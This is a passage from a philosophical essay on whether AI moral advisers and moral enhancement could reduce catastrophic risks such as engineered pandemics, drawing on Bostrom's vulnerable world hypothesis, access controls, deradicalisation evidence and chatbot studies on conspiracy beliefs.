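This would suit the biologist. Last year she said she wanted to put safety before her career. On Thursday she learns that a rival is close to the same result, and she writes that such scruples are naive. The adviser would ask what had changed. If the rival is about to publish the method anyway, withholding it would achieve less, and that reason is worth examining. But if she just can't bear to come second, she would have to admit it. A tool that held decent people to their calmer judgement might well prevent some of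 the dangerous things they can do under pressure.

The same mechanism could have the opposite effect on someone whose settled values are terrible. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An adviser that treated Huck's sympathy as weakness would have encouraged him to hand Jim over. Similarly, if a man planned an attack for a year and lost his nerve on the morning, an adviser built to serve his long-held aims might ask whether he was making excuses. Lang doesn't want the adviser always to side with the older values, but it is hard to see how it could distinguish moral improvement from a passing weakness without some view about which values are better.

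Lang also considers the danger to autonomy. People tend to give machines too much authority, so a user might believe a machine's false statement about what they "really" value, and the statement could come true because they believed it. Lang replies that advertisers, politicians and friends already shape people's values, usually with less consent, and that users could choose a more restrained style of advice. This reply is reasonable for a confident user with plenty of friends, but Lang accepts that the risk is greater for isolated and impressionable people.

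### Assistants that leave the values open

Lara's own proposal, which began as joint work with Jan Deckers, is a Socratic assistant. The user first offers a provisional answer. The assistant then checks the facts behind it, asks what the important words mean, looks for contradictions and fallacies, and explains what the main ethical theories imply about the question, but it doesn't give a verdict. Lara would not give the assistant a human or animal shape or let it imitate emotion, so that users don't become attached to it and start to defer to it. In 2021 Lara still thought computers were too slow and clumsy in conversation to match a human teacher, but that obstacle has since gone.

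The biologist might first say that she will publish everything because science should be open. The assistant would ask whether "open" means sharing the method as well as the finding, and what evidence she has that other laboratories need the method to recognise dangerous strains. It would also ask whether she would say the same of a chemist who had found an easy way to make nerve gas. She might then decide to publish the finding and share the method only with vetted laboratories, an option she hadn't considered, or she might answer every question carefully and still publish everything.

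Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) provide the main support for this approach in *Rage against the authority machines*. They want artificial moral advisers to inspire people rather than act as authorities. In one of their examples, two friends are thinking of going for a walk, and one can either tell the other that it is raining or point to the window. If the speaker points, the listener sees the rain and no longer has to trust the speaker. Inspiration can even come from an ignorant or insincere source. In another example, a colleague jokes that a scientist has botched her statistics, and she realises that she has.

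Like Persson and Savulescu, Landes and colleagues count only better motives as moral enhancement. Following advice doesn't by itself produce better motives, and people who lose access to the adviser go back to behaving as they did before. Suppose the biologist withholds her method only because the adviser recommended it. If she then hears that a rival's company had tampered with the software, she no longer has a reason to withhold it. The news would make no difference if she had seen for herself what a stranger could do with the method.

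This is a good argument for understanding over obedience, and it bears directly on whether a change would last. But some deference is unavoidable. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn by inspiration only what they can check. The biologist can judge the virology, but she can't find out for herself whether a terrorist group is looking for such a method. She also has to care about the answer, because knowing that a method could kill strangers won't move someone who doesn't mind if strangers die.

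Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of a Socratic partner but find this one too bland. The real Socrates, they write, was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", with views of his own. They would build several AI partners, each trained in a different tradition, to argue with the user and with each other. A virtual Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher, might ask the biologist why she lets her reputation govern her when she can't control it. A virtual Confucius might ask what she owes to her teachers and colleagues. A virtual utilitarian would ask her to estimate the benefits and harms. The user would remain in charge, like the editor of a book with several authors.

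Such a system is now plausible. Experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett often mistook the output of a language model trained on his work for his own writing, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser made from several language models. Volkman and Gabriels accept that disagreement among the sages would make decisions harder, but they regard this as a virtue because they think people become wiser by struggling with hard questions. That argument works well for a philosophy course but is less convincing for someone who has to decide soon. A user could also follow only the sage who agreed with them, though they would at least have heard the others.

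### The price of neutrality

Berber judges these designs by whether they improve conduct, respect autonomy and preserve people's own moral skills, and finds that none does all three. Berber recommends developing a variety of tools for different users and weaknesses. That is sensible advice for everyday morality, but catastrophic risk depends partly on people who would choose whichever tool suits their purpose.

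Volkman and Gabriels describe the underlying problem as a dilemma. An adviser that only makes people consistent and well informed respects their different values but does little to make them better people. If it pushes them towards particular values, those who start with the wrong ones must either obey it, which leaves the machine deciding again, or stay as they are. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz had objected that neutral advisers will make users who enter bad values more consistently wrong. Volkman and Gabriels think this objection is important but easy to exaggerate, because greater clarity and knowledge help anyone already on a path to moral improvement. That is a fair answer for the biologist, whose problems are ignorance and haste, but not for someone who wants to cause a pandemic.

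Consistency could make a person with murderous beliefs more dangerous. Some such people probably don't act on their beliefs because they are squeamish, or fond of particular people whom their doctrine condemns. A neutral adviser would point out the contradiction between their beliefs and their behavior. Lara's assistant would also recommend how to carry out the user's decision. Lara wants it to help users imagine what others feel, through virtual reality if necessary. But Lara deliberately separates this ability from any wish to help, because concern for others would be a substantive value, and without that concern a torturer can use the ability too.

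Lara replies that neutral procedures exclude more than they seem to. Many moral positions, such as hatred that depends on a conspiracy theory, fail once their holders have to be consistent, define their terms and get the facts right. But someone who believes that people cause more suffering than they are worth, and that the world would be better without them, may have all the facts right and never contradict themselves.

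Lang considers how the personalised adviser should treat an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely wants to eliminate disability, by coercion if necessary. One could accept that a useful technology will also help some people like this, or exclude repugnant values, much as commercial chatbots already refuse to help with murder or the release of a disease. Lang prefers a third response, which is that close questioning would tend to weaken bad values, so the eugenicist would end up better than if left alone. This is a guess about psychology, and Lang presents it conditionally. Refusal is more dependable, but it only withholds some help and doesn't change the eugenicist's values.

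How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 biologists mean well, and each has a 2% chance of releasing something dangerous by mistake. The other ten don't care about the consequences, and each has a 50% chance of releasing something dangerous, which brings the expected total to about 25 releases. If a neutral adviser halves the well-meaning biologists' chance of a mistake and raises the others' chance of a release to 60%, the total falls to about 16. But if only releases by the ten could lead to a catastrophe, the adviser has increased the risk by a fifth, because their expected releases rise from five to six.

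An AI adviser could take a reasonable middle course by openly defending a few values, such as not risking mass death for the sake of a career or a cause, and leaving the rest to the user. A long list of values, the same for everyone, would bring its own danger. Like the teacher in Sparrow's comparison, the adviser would leave users able to argue back. Klincewicz proposed an adviser that argues for substantive moral views and tries to persuade the user, and Giubilini and Savulescu hope that theirs might one day even become a "persuader". Strict neutrality may be impossible anyway because, as Lang points out, something has to determine which questions a Socratic assistant asks.

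Such an adviser would share the main weakness of voluntary moral bioenhancement, which is that a would-be attacker could refuse it. Lara concedes that only people who already believe, to some extent, that life needs examining would tolerate a Socratic assistant's questions.

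## The case that changing values can prevent only a little

Suppose an AI adviser got past that reluctance and talked half of the world's would-be mass murderers out of their plans. Bostrom (2019) suggests in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the danger from them would more plausibly fall by 5 or 10% than by half, because if a weapon is destructive enough, those who remain can still cause the catastrophe.

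Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes a great deal first. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

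Bostrom thinks the world is exposed to catastrophe because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what the law forbids, no authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Moral enhancement would change only the motives. Bostrom calls this "preference modification" and expects it to help more with some kinds of danger than others.

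### How a technology could make the world vulnerable

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough. Any bright science student could then have destroyed a city, and sooner or later some would have. Bostrom calls this most extreme form of misuse risk a Type-1 vulnerability.

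The people who would use such a bomb are the apocalyptic residual. They might act out of hatred or revenge, because of delusions, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it no matter what the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. This is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise figure.

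A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a virus that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

War can threaten civilization without anyone in the apocalyptic residual. From the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side was thought unable to find, so neither could strike first without suffering retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first would have escaped fairly lightly, and each side would have known that the other knew this. Bostrom uses the term "Type-2a vulnerability" for cases where a technology gives a few powerful actors a strong incentive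 to do something devastating.

A Type-2b vulnerability gives many people an incentive to cause small harms that add up, as with climate change. Bostrom imagines a worse version, in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

Some disasters would need no bad motive. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American physicists expected a bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. If physicists had been similarly wrong in concluding that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere, they would have killed everyone. Kinder physicists might have checked their calculations more carefully, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

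### Why halving the attackers might barely help

Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10% comes from uncertainty about how many attackers a future technology would require. One might be enough, or it might take several hundred, each destroying a city. Bostrom therefore suggests treating each tenfold range as about equally likely, so the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual then prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between half the residual and the whole of it, which is a small part of the range.

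Bostrom doesn't give a formula, but a simple one reproduces his figures. If the number of willing people needed is spread evenly on this logarithmic scale from one upward, the chance that N are enough is proportional to the logarithm of N. For example, halving the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers its natural logarithm from 8.99 to 8.29, which cuts the risk by about 7.7%. The cut would be about 10% starting from 1,000 people and 5% starting from a million.

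Halving the risk would require halving the logarithm, which means reducing the residual from 8,000 people to about 89, the square root of 8,000. Moral enhancement would therefore have to change the minds of nearly 99% of these people, who are the least likely to want it.

This result depends on the even spread. If a catastrophe were known to require exactly 5,000 attackers, halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent it, but if it were known to require only one, halving would achieve nothing. The range matters too. Bostrom suggests that a weapon able to kill at least a million people might be about equally likely to kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, would take 1,200 attackers in the mildest case and only one or two in the two worst. Four thousand willing people are enough in all five cases,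 so halving the residual from 8,000 would not help. The residual would have to fall below 1,200 to prevent even the mildest.

This pessimism also depends on every willing person obtaining the weapon and using it successfully, and real attackers often fail.

### When most attackers fail

Suppose instead that one successful attack is enough, but that each of n attackers independently has only a small chance p of succeeding. As in the earlier example of a million potential attackers, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Two invented cases give very different answers:

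| Attackers | Each one's chance of success | Risk | Risk with half as many attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The risk that at least one attacker succeeds depends on the expected number of successes, which is the number of attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success. While that figure is well below one, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of attackers. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, 100 attackers give an expected 0.1 successes, and halving their number roughly halves the risk. With 10,000 attackers the expected number is ten, so somebody will almost certainly succeed even if half of them drop out.

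Bostrom's 5 or 10% is therefore an average over technologies that might arrive, not a general law about changing motives. Many of those technologies would be so destructive that the number of remaining attackers would hardly matter. The present looks more like the case with 100 attackers. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that bioterrorism has been extremely rare and has done little damage so far, and attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. As long as those limits hold, removing half of the capable attackers would remove nearly half of the risk from them.

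The calculation also leaves out time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives the chance that a civilization survives y years as (1 − P)^(E × y), where E is the number of people or groups able to end it and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The median wait before a catastrophe is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Halving E or P doubles that wait, even when it hardly changes the chance that a catastrophe eventually happens. If the chances in the table are yearly, the median wait goes from about 70 years to 140 with 100 attackers, but only from 25 days to 51 with 10,000.

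In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had published at least five scientific papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough measure of how many might one day be able to misuse genetic engineering. The paper calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilization, the median wait for one would be 3.8 years. If only the 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars could do it, the wait would be 251 years. Halving everyone's willingness to create such a plague would double these waits to about 7.7 and 500 years. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms today. But they help show when a delay is worth having. Four extra years could be decisive if a vaccine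 or detection system were three years away, but would otherwise only postpone the disaster.

Sotos also calculates how well people would have to behave if the means to end civilization became routine. He imagines a million hospital employees who write genetic programs for individual patients and put them into viruses, perhaps to treat cancer. To keep the ten-year risk to 1%, each employee's yearly chance of ending civilization would have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature may not allow. And if even one capable person is certain to act, the catastrophe comes immediately, however well the others behave.

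### A small change in everyone

The calculations so far have assumed that the number of willing people falls by half. An AI adviser for the general public would instead make many people slightly better, which could reduce the number of extreme people by a surprising amount.

Suppose readiness to harm strangers follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the average are dangerous. They make up about 32 people in a million, or some 253,000 worldwide. If everyone's readiness falls by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a small effect, the danger line is then 4.2 standard deviations above the new average. Only 13 people in a million are beyond it, so the number of dangerous people falls by about 58%, to 107,000. The share of people more than one standard deviation above the old average falls by only about 27%,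 because a bell curve thins out faster further from the middle.

This is the best answer to the objection that making ordinary people kinder doesn't make the world safer from murderers. But it works only if the extreme people change as much as everyone else. If they don't take part, their number stays the same however much the average improves. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* makes the related point that drugs and genetic changes would have to reach the whole of society to work as their advocates promise.

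This gain also depends on the spread of the trait staying the same. If the standard deviation grew by 5%, the danger line would again be four standard deviations from the average, and the gain would disappear. That could happen if an adviser made most of its users gentler but reinforced the hatred of a few. Some would-be mass murderers might also belong to a separate group, made dangerous by a delusion or doctrine that has little to do with how kind they were before, rather than to the far end of a bell curve.

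It is also not always clear which way to shift the trait. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral bioenhancement could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous and others less so. Greater compassion should restrain someone who wants revenge, but it might strengthen the resolve of someone who wants to end humanity in order to end suffering.

Even if everything went well, the size of the benefit would depend on the earlier assumptions. Cutting 8,000 willing people by 58% leaves about 3,400. If the number of attackers needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the risk falls by just under 10%. If one success is enough but attackers are few and usually fail, the risk falls by almost 58%.

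### Leaders who fear each other

Bostrom is more hopeful about war, because it depends on only a few people. A world in which striking first is safe would be much less frightening if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks making even a few powerful states more peaceful would be difficult, but less difficult than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

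Better motives could help by making a government tolerate more suspicion before it strikes first. In an invented example, a government regards suffering a first strike as a loss of 100 and launching one as a loss of 10, because of fallout, economic damage and some guilt. By that reckoning, it should strike whenever it thinks the chance that the other side will attack is above 10%. If its leaders cared more about the other side's civilians, they might regard launching a strike as a loss of 40, and would then wait until the chance was above 40%.

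The other side also has to know that a country's leaders have changed, or it remains just as tempted to strike. Finns and Swedes have good reason to trust each other from long experience, and are not simply nicer than other people. An AI adviser that privately improved one president's character would not create that kind of trust. If the rival wanted conquest rather than safety, a gentler president might even make an attack more attractive.

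Leaders with good motives can also have a strong moral reason to take a terrible risk. Bostrom imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and might have decided that a 1% chance of killing everyone was better than a Nazi monopoly. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

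*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. The Soviet Union developed pathogens that were more virulent and harder to treat. There is no evidence that any state has tried to build one that could end humanity, but deterrence could give states a reason to, particularly if the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed. A more compassionate government would be less willing to use such a weapon, yet it might still build one to deter an enemy. An inspection system that both sides trusted would address their fear of each other more directly.

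### Small gains for billions of people

In Bostrom's example of many small harms, an action saves each person who takes it a certain share of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% could be enough to persuade half of humanity, judging partly by how little most people give to global charities.

Suppose a typical person would give up 1% of their income to avoid a harmful action, and a dramatic increase in altruism doubles this to 2%. The increase prevents a catastrophe only if the action saves people between 1% and 2% of their income. Below 1%, most people would have refused anyway, and above 2%, half of them still give in. If the savings from different harmful technologies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100% of income, about one technology in ten would fall between 1% and 2%.

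This result depends on what is known about the saving. If a particular technology were known to save people 1.5% of their income, doubling their altruism would be decisive. Bostrom also admits that charity may be a poor guide, because people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to help with someone else's.

More importantly, each person in the example decides alone. Voters can tax or ban the action, and then it stops being profitable even for people whose morals haven't changed. Suppose 48% of voters support such a tax, and their support depends on a normally distributed concern for others. Raising everyone's concern by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support to about 56%. The extra concern might be far too weak to make people give up 3% of their income while their neighbours kept theirs, but strong enough to make them vote for a rule that applied to everybody.

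In a note that cites Persson and Savulescu, Bostrom accepts that slightly more benevolent people might move society towards more cooperation and stronger institutions, even if few of them refused to do harm. His low estimates don't include this effect, which is probably the best reason to improve the morals of ordinary people. It could also reduce misuse and war if voters supported stricter laboratory security or arms control. The improvement would still have to reach enough countries, since one that refused to limit its emissions could undo part of what the others achieved.

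### Changing motives or limiting access

To carry out an attack, a person must be both willing and able. In the formulas above, halving the share of people who are willing has the same effect as halving the share who have the means. In practice, though, limiting access can often reduce risk much more than changing values can.

If one person in a million were willing to destroy civilization and anyone could do it, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 potential attackers. If laws and locked laboratories restricted the means to 10,000 people who were no worse than average, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.01. Changing motives alone would have to make willingness 800,000 times rarer to achieve the same reduction. The 10,000 may be worse than average, though, because someone who wants a weapon can train for a job that gives access to it. Screening is meant to keep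 such people out, and employers can do it by choosing trustworthy applicants, without having to improve anyone's morals.

Access controls also work on people who don't cooperate. A grieving or vengeful technician can ignore an adviser's arguments but can't order a dangerous virus from a company that refuses to make it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. The Forum post similarly recommends measures such as better safeguards on AI systems that could help people make biological weapons. According to the post, large numbers of people would already be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

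But these controls have gaps. Bostrom points out that a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and that current controls focus on samples of dangerous microbes when information is becoming the greater concern. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. Controls on materials would also be useless if a bomb required only glass, metal and a battery.

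How dangerous knowledge is depends on who has it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that a discovery can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a potential bioterrorist who lacks the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, since they probably know it already, but it could be a serious mistake if the likely attackers are a large number of amateurs.

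Which of these is more likely depends largely on how many difficult steps an attack involves. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models an attack as a chain in which every step must succeed. Weak attackers are far more numerous than powerful ones but more likely to fail at each step. In an invented example, 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing each step, and ten well-funded programmes each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the amateurs and about six for the programmes. If it takes two, the expected numbers are 100 and about eight.

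The model supports using access controls to prevent technology from removing steps, and it implies that protecting the hardest step is most useful because that step limits attackers most. It also suggests that changing motives would matter while attacks remain difficult. The dangerous people are then mostly members of well-funded organisations, who are few enough to identify, and a change of heart in one of them could stop a whole programme. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

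Access controls can't solve every problem that moral enhancement fails to solve. A president has access to nuclear weapons because of the office, and billions of people need energy to live. These people can't simply be denied access, so their motives and incentives matter more.

Bostrom thinks the only general protection against weapons that anyone could make would be the ability to catch attackers before they act. He describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The tag's name is deliberately Orwellian, and he warns that such a system could help a despotic regime stay in power. He considers the danger from such weapons a reason to build the system, but doesn't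 conclude that the world should.

### Can the apocalyptic residual shrink?

Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, replies that Bostrom says too little about why people want to destroy civilization. Ćirković, who had earlier defended voluntary moral bioenhancement with Rakić, warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. Its members change from year to year, and people join it partly because of their experiences. A society could therefore prevent some people from joining and persuade others to leave.

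The main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to do forced labour. Years later, at a secret radio base, she receives a warning from another planet not to reply, but she replies anyway and invites its inhabitants to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant part of the apocalyptic residual by teaching some people to glorify death and making others, like Ye, despise humanity.

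A novel can make this believable without showing how common it is. Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whose radical environmentalism turned him against humanity, so even in the story persecution isn't the only cause. Ćirković asks for more research and doesn't estimate how many people better policies would keep out of the residual. Still, the basic point doesn't depend on totalitarianism. Whatever the cause, the number of would-be mass murderers depends on how many people become willing each year and how long they stay willing.

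Suppose 800 people a year become willing to destroy civilization and stay that way for ten years on average, so that there are 8,000 of them at any time. If prevention halved the number who joined and deradicalisation halved the time they stayed, 2,000 would be left. That would be a great achievement, but under Bostrom's even spread it would cut the risk by only about 15%. Ćirković has a good answer to the idea that the residual can't shrink, and a weaker one to the claim that shrinking it would achieve little. Ćirković partly addresses the second by suggesting that even the most dangerous technologies would probably require several people to coordinate, and by borrowing Bostrom's point that gaining a little time can be valuable.

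The reply is more troubling for Bostrom's preferred remedies. If surveillance and policing gradually became totalitarian, they could radicalise more people into becoming attackers. If surveillance stopped 90% of attackers but the resentment it caused doubled their number, a fifth as many would get through as before, so people would still be safer. If it stopped only half, just as many would get through as before, and everyone would have lost their privacy without becoming any safer.

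Ćirković offers these ideas as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that drastic surveillance might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough. But the ideas change what a moral remedy would look like. Preventing someone from becoming like Ye Wenjie would mean stopping the kind of persecution that embittered her, which is a political task. An AI adviser that talked to her afterwards could at most try to help her keep some affection for other people, and only if she wanted to talk to it.

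## Who would have to change and whether they can be reached

The people who most need moral improvement have the least reason to seek it. Someone who enjoys cruelty or gains from it doesn't want to change, and someone devoted to a murderous cause thinks everyone else needs correcting. Their reluctance can remove nearly all the benefit of an AI adviser that people choose whether to use. Suppose half the population uses one, and it makes half of its dangerous users harmless. The number of dangerous people falls by a quarter if they use it as often as everyone else, but by only 1% if one in fifty of them uses it, however much it helps other people.

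General-purpose assistants make it easier to reach people who aren't looking for moral advice. A would-be attacker may already use one for letters, code or company, and might mention a grievance to it. But they can hide the plan, change the subject or switch to a model whose replies don't challenge them. How much this matters differs among would-be mass killers, malevolent leaders, people with special access to dangerous technology, and the general public.

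### Would-be mass killers

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had earlier tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing people could be a kindness because it sent their souls to a better rebirth.

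Asahara would hardly have welcomed a moral adviser, but some of his followers still had a conscience that one could have appealed to. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who released sarin on one of the trains, later said he had hesitated when he looked at a woman near him. He released it anyway, and afterwards confessed and expressed remorse. Aum depended heavily on one chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, to make its sarin. Changing his mind might have prevented the attack, even if changing the minds of a thousand ordinary members probably would have made no difference. But by then he was living among believers in a group that had killed a member who wanted to leave, so an adviser would have had a much better chance of influencing him before he joined.

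The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the case is an exception to the selection problem, because Ivins had sought psychiatric help, but that help did not stop him from sending the letters. He kept his access to anthrax even after telling a counsellor in 2000 about a plan to poison a young woman.

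### Attackers with a conscience

Aum's doctrine also illustrates why Torres fears that moral enhancement could restrain vengeful killers but embolden idealistic ones. Torres's *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

Whether the harm would outweigh the benefit depends on how many attackers are idealists. Suppose a treatment halves the number of hateful attackers and doubles the number of idealistic ones. If, of 100 attackers, 90 are hateful and ten are idealists, the total falls to 65. The total would rise only if idealists made up more than a third of all attackers. But if people can refuse, and all the idealists take the treatment while only one in ten of the hateful attackers does, the total rises to about 105. Voluntary enhancement could therefore be worse than either of the options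 that Torres accepts.

The objection has some historical support. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. But the essay describes fanatics as people who are morally certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. Greater sympathy for outsiders would weaken that division. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) also cites surveys that link support for political violence to sadistic and psychopathic traits, which suggests that many violent extremists have too little compassion. But surveys of attitudes may miss the rare idealist who would actually attack.

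The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a similar worry, as he expects enhancement to produce mistaken moral judgements. *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* replies that strengthening one moral capacity need not make a person's judgement worse, and that ordinary judgement is too unreliable to serve as the standard. This is a fair defence of enhancement in general, but it is less reassuring about mass killing, where a few bad cases could outweigh many good ones.

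Torres's objection is strongest against anything that makes people act more firmly on what they already believe, as a neutral AI adviser might. An adviser could instead challenge an idealist's certainty by asking how they know that everyone would be better off dead, but this would help only if the idealist was willing to consider the question.

### Talking people out of extremism

Deradicalisation programmes try to persuade extremists to give up their beliefs, or at least to stop using violence. They are the closest thing to a test of whether dangerous people can be morally improved, and the evidence that they work is weak.

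Saudi Arabia's deradicalisation programme offered debates with clerics and help with finding work, marrying and returning to family life. Officials reported that very few graduates went back to violence. But the programme mostly took people who had supported militants rather than carried out attacks, and many of them might have stayed out of trouble anyway. In 2009 the government published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom had gone through the programme after their release from Guantanamo Bay. One of them became the deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

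A better study comes from Sri Lanka, where the psychologist David Webber and colleagues compared former Tamil Tigers who received a full rehabilitation programme with others who received very little. Support for extremism fell more in the full-programme group. But assignment to the groups was not random, and the detainees had an obvious reason to give the answers their captors wanted. The Tigers had also just lost their war completely, so continuing to fight may have looked pointless.

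Reoffending is the outcome that matters, but few released terrorists reoffend, so researchers would find a programme's effect hard to measure even in a carefully designed study. If 5% would reoffend without help, a programme that achieved nothing could still report a 95% success rate. If a programme halved reoffending to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few countries release that many.

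A low average rate can also hide a dangerous exception. Usman Khan had taken part in two British deradicalisation schemes before he killed two people at a prisoner education event in London in 2019. A programme that works on most participants is still very worthwhile for preventing knife attacks, but one person who fakes reform could cancel its benefits if he has a weapon that can kill millions.

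Ćirković suggests that people embittered by totalitarian rule may be easier to win back, because opposing such a regime probably reflects some sound moral sense. This is plausible, but Ćirković offers it as an intuition. Besides arguments, the programmes also gave people a job, a family that would take them back, and sometimes protection from former comrades. An AI adviser can help someone look for those things but can't provide them.

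### What chatbots did for conspiracy believers

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide better evidence that AI can influence people who seem unreachable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers described a theory they accepted and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for three rounds with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific evidence, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to around 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the effect was still present two months later.

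In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, which it had published. According to Phelan's summary of the notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). So the finding looks solid despite the errors.

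Conversations with AI have also weakened more hostile beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were false, and tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to the facts people raised. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that such conversations durably weakened belief in those theories and also made people view Jews more favourably. The change in how people viewed Jews is closer to a moral change, since it concerns how they feel about a group as well as what they think is true.

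The strongest election deniers changed the most, which is encouraging because a small general improvement helps most if extreme people improve too. They may have changed more partly because people at the top of a scale have more room to move down. A survey's strongest deniers are also still much less extreme than rioters. But the result is evidence against the idea that firm believers can't be persuaded.

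All these people had agreed to take part in a study and risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas an extremist might lose friends, status and the belief that years of sacrifice had meant something. The experiments also almost certainly included no would-be mass killers. If one person in a million is willing to destroy civilization, as Bostrom guesses, the expected number among 2,044 people is about 0.002. Even if they were a hundred times more common among conspiracy believers, it would be only 0.2.

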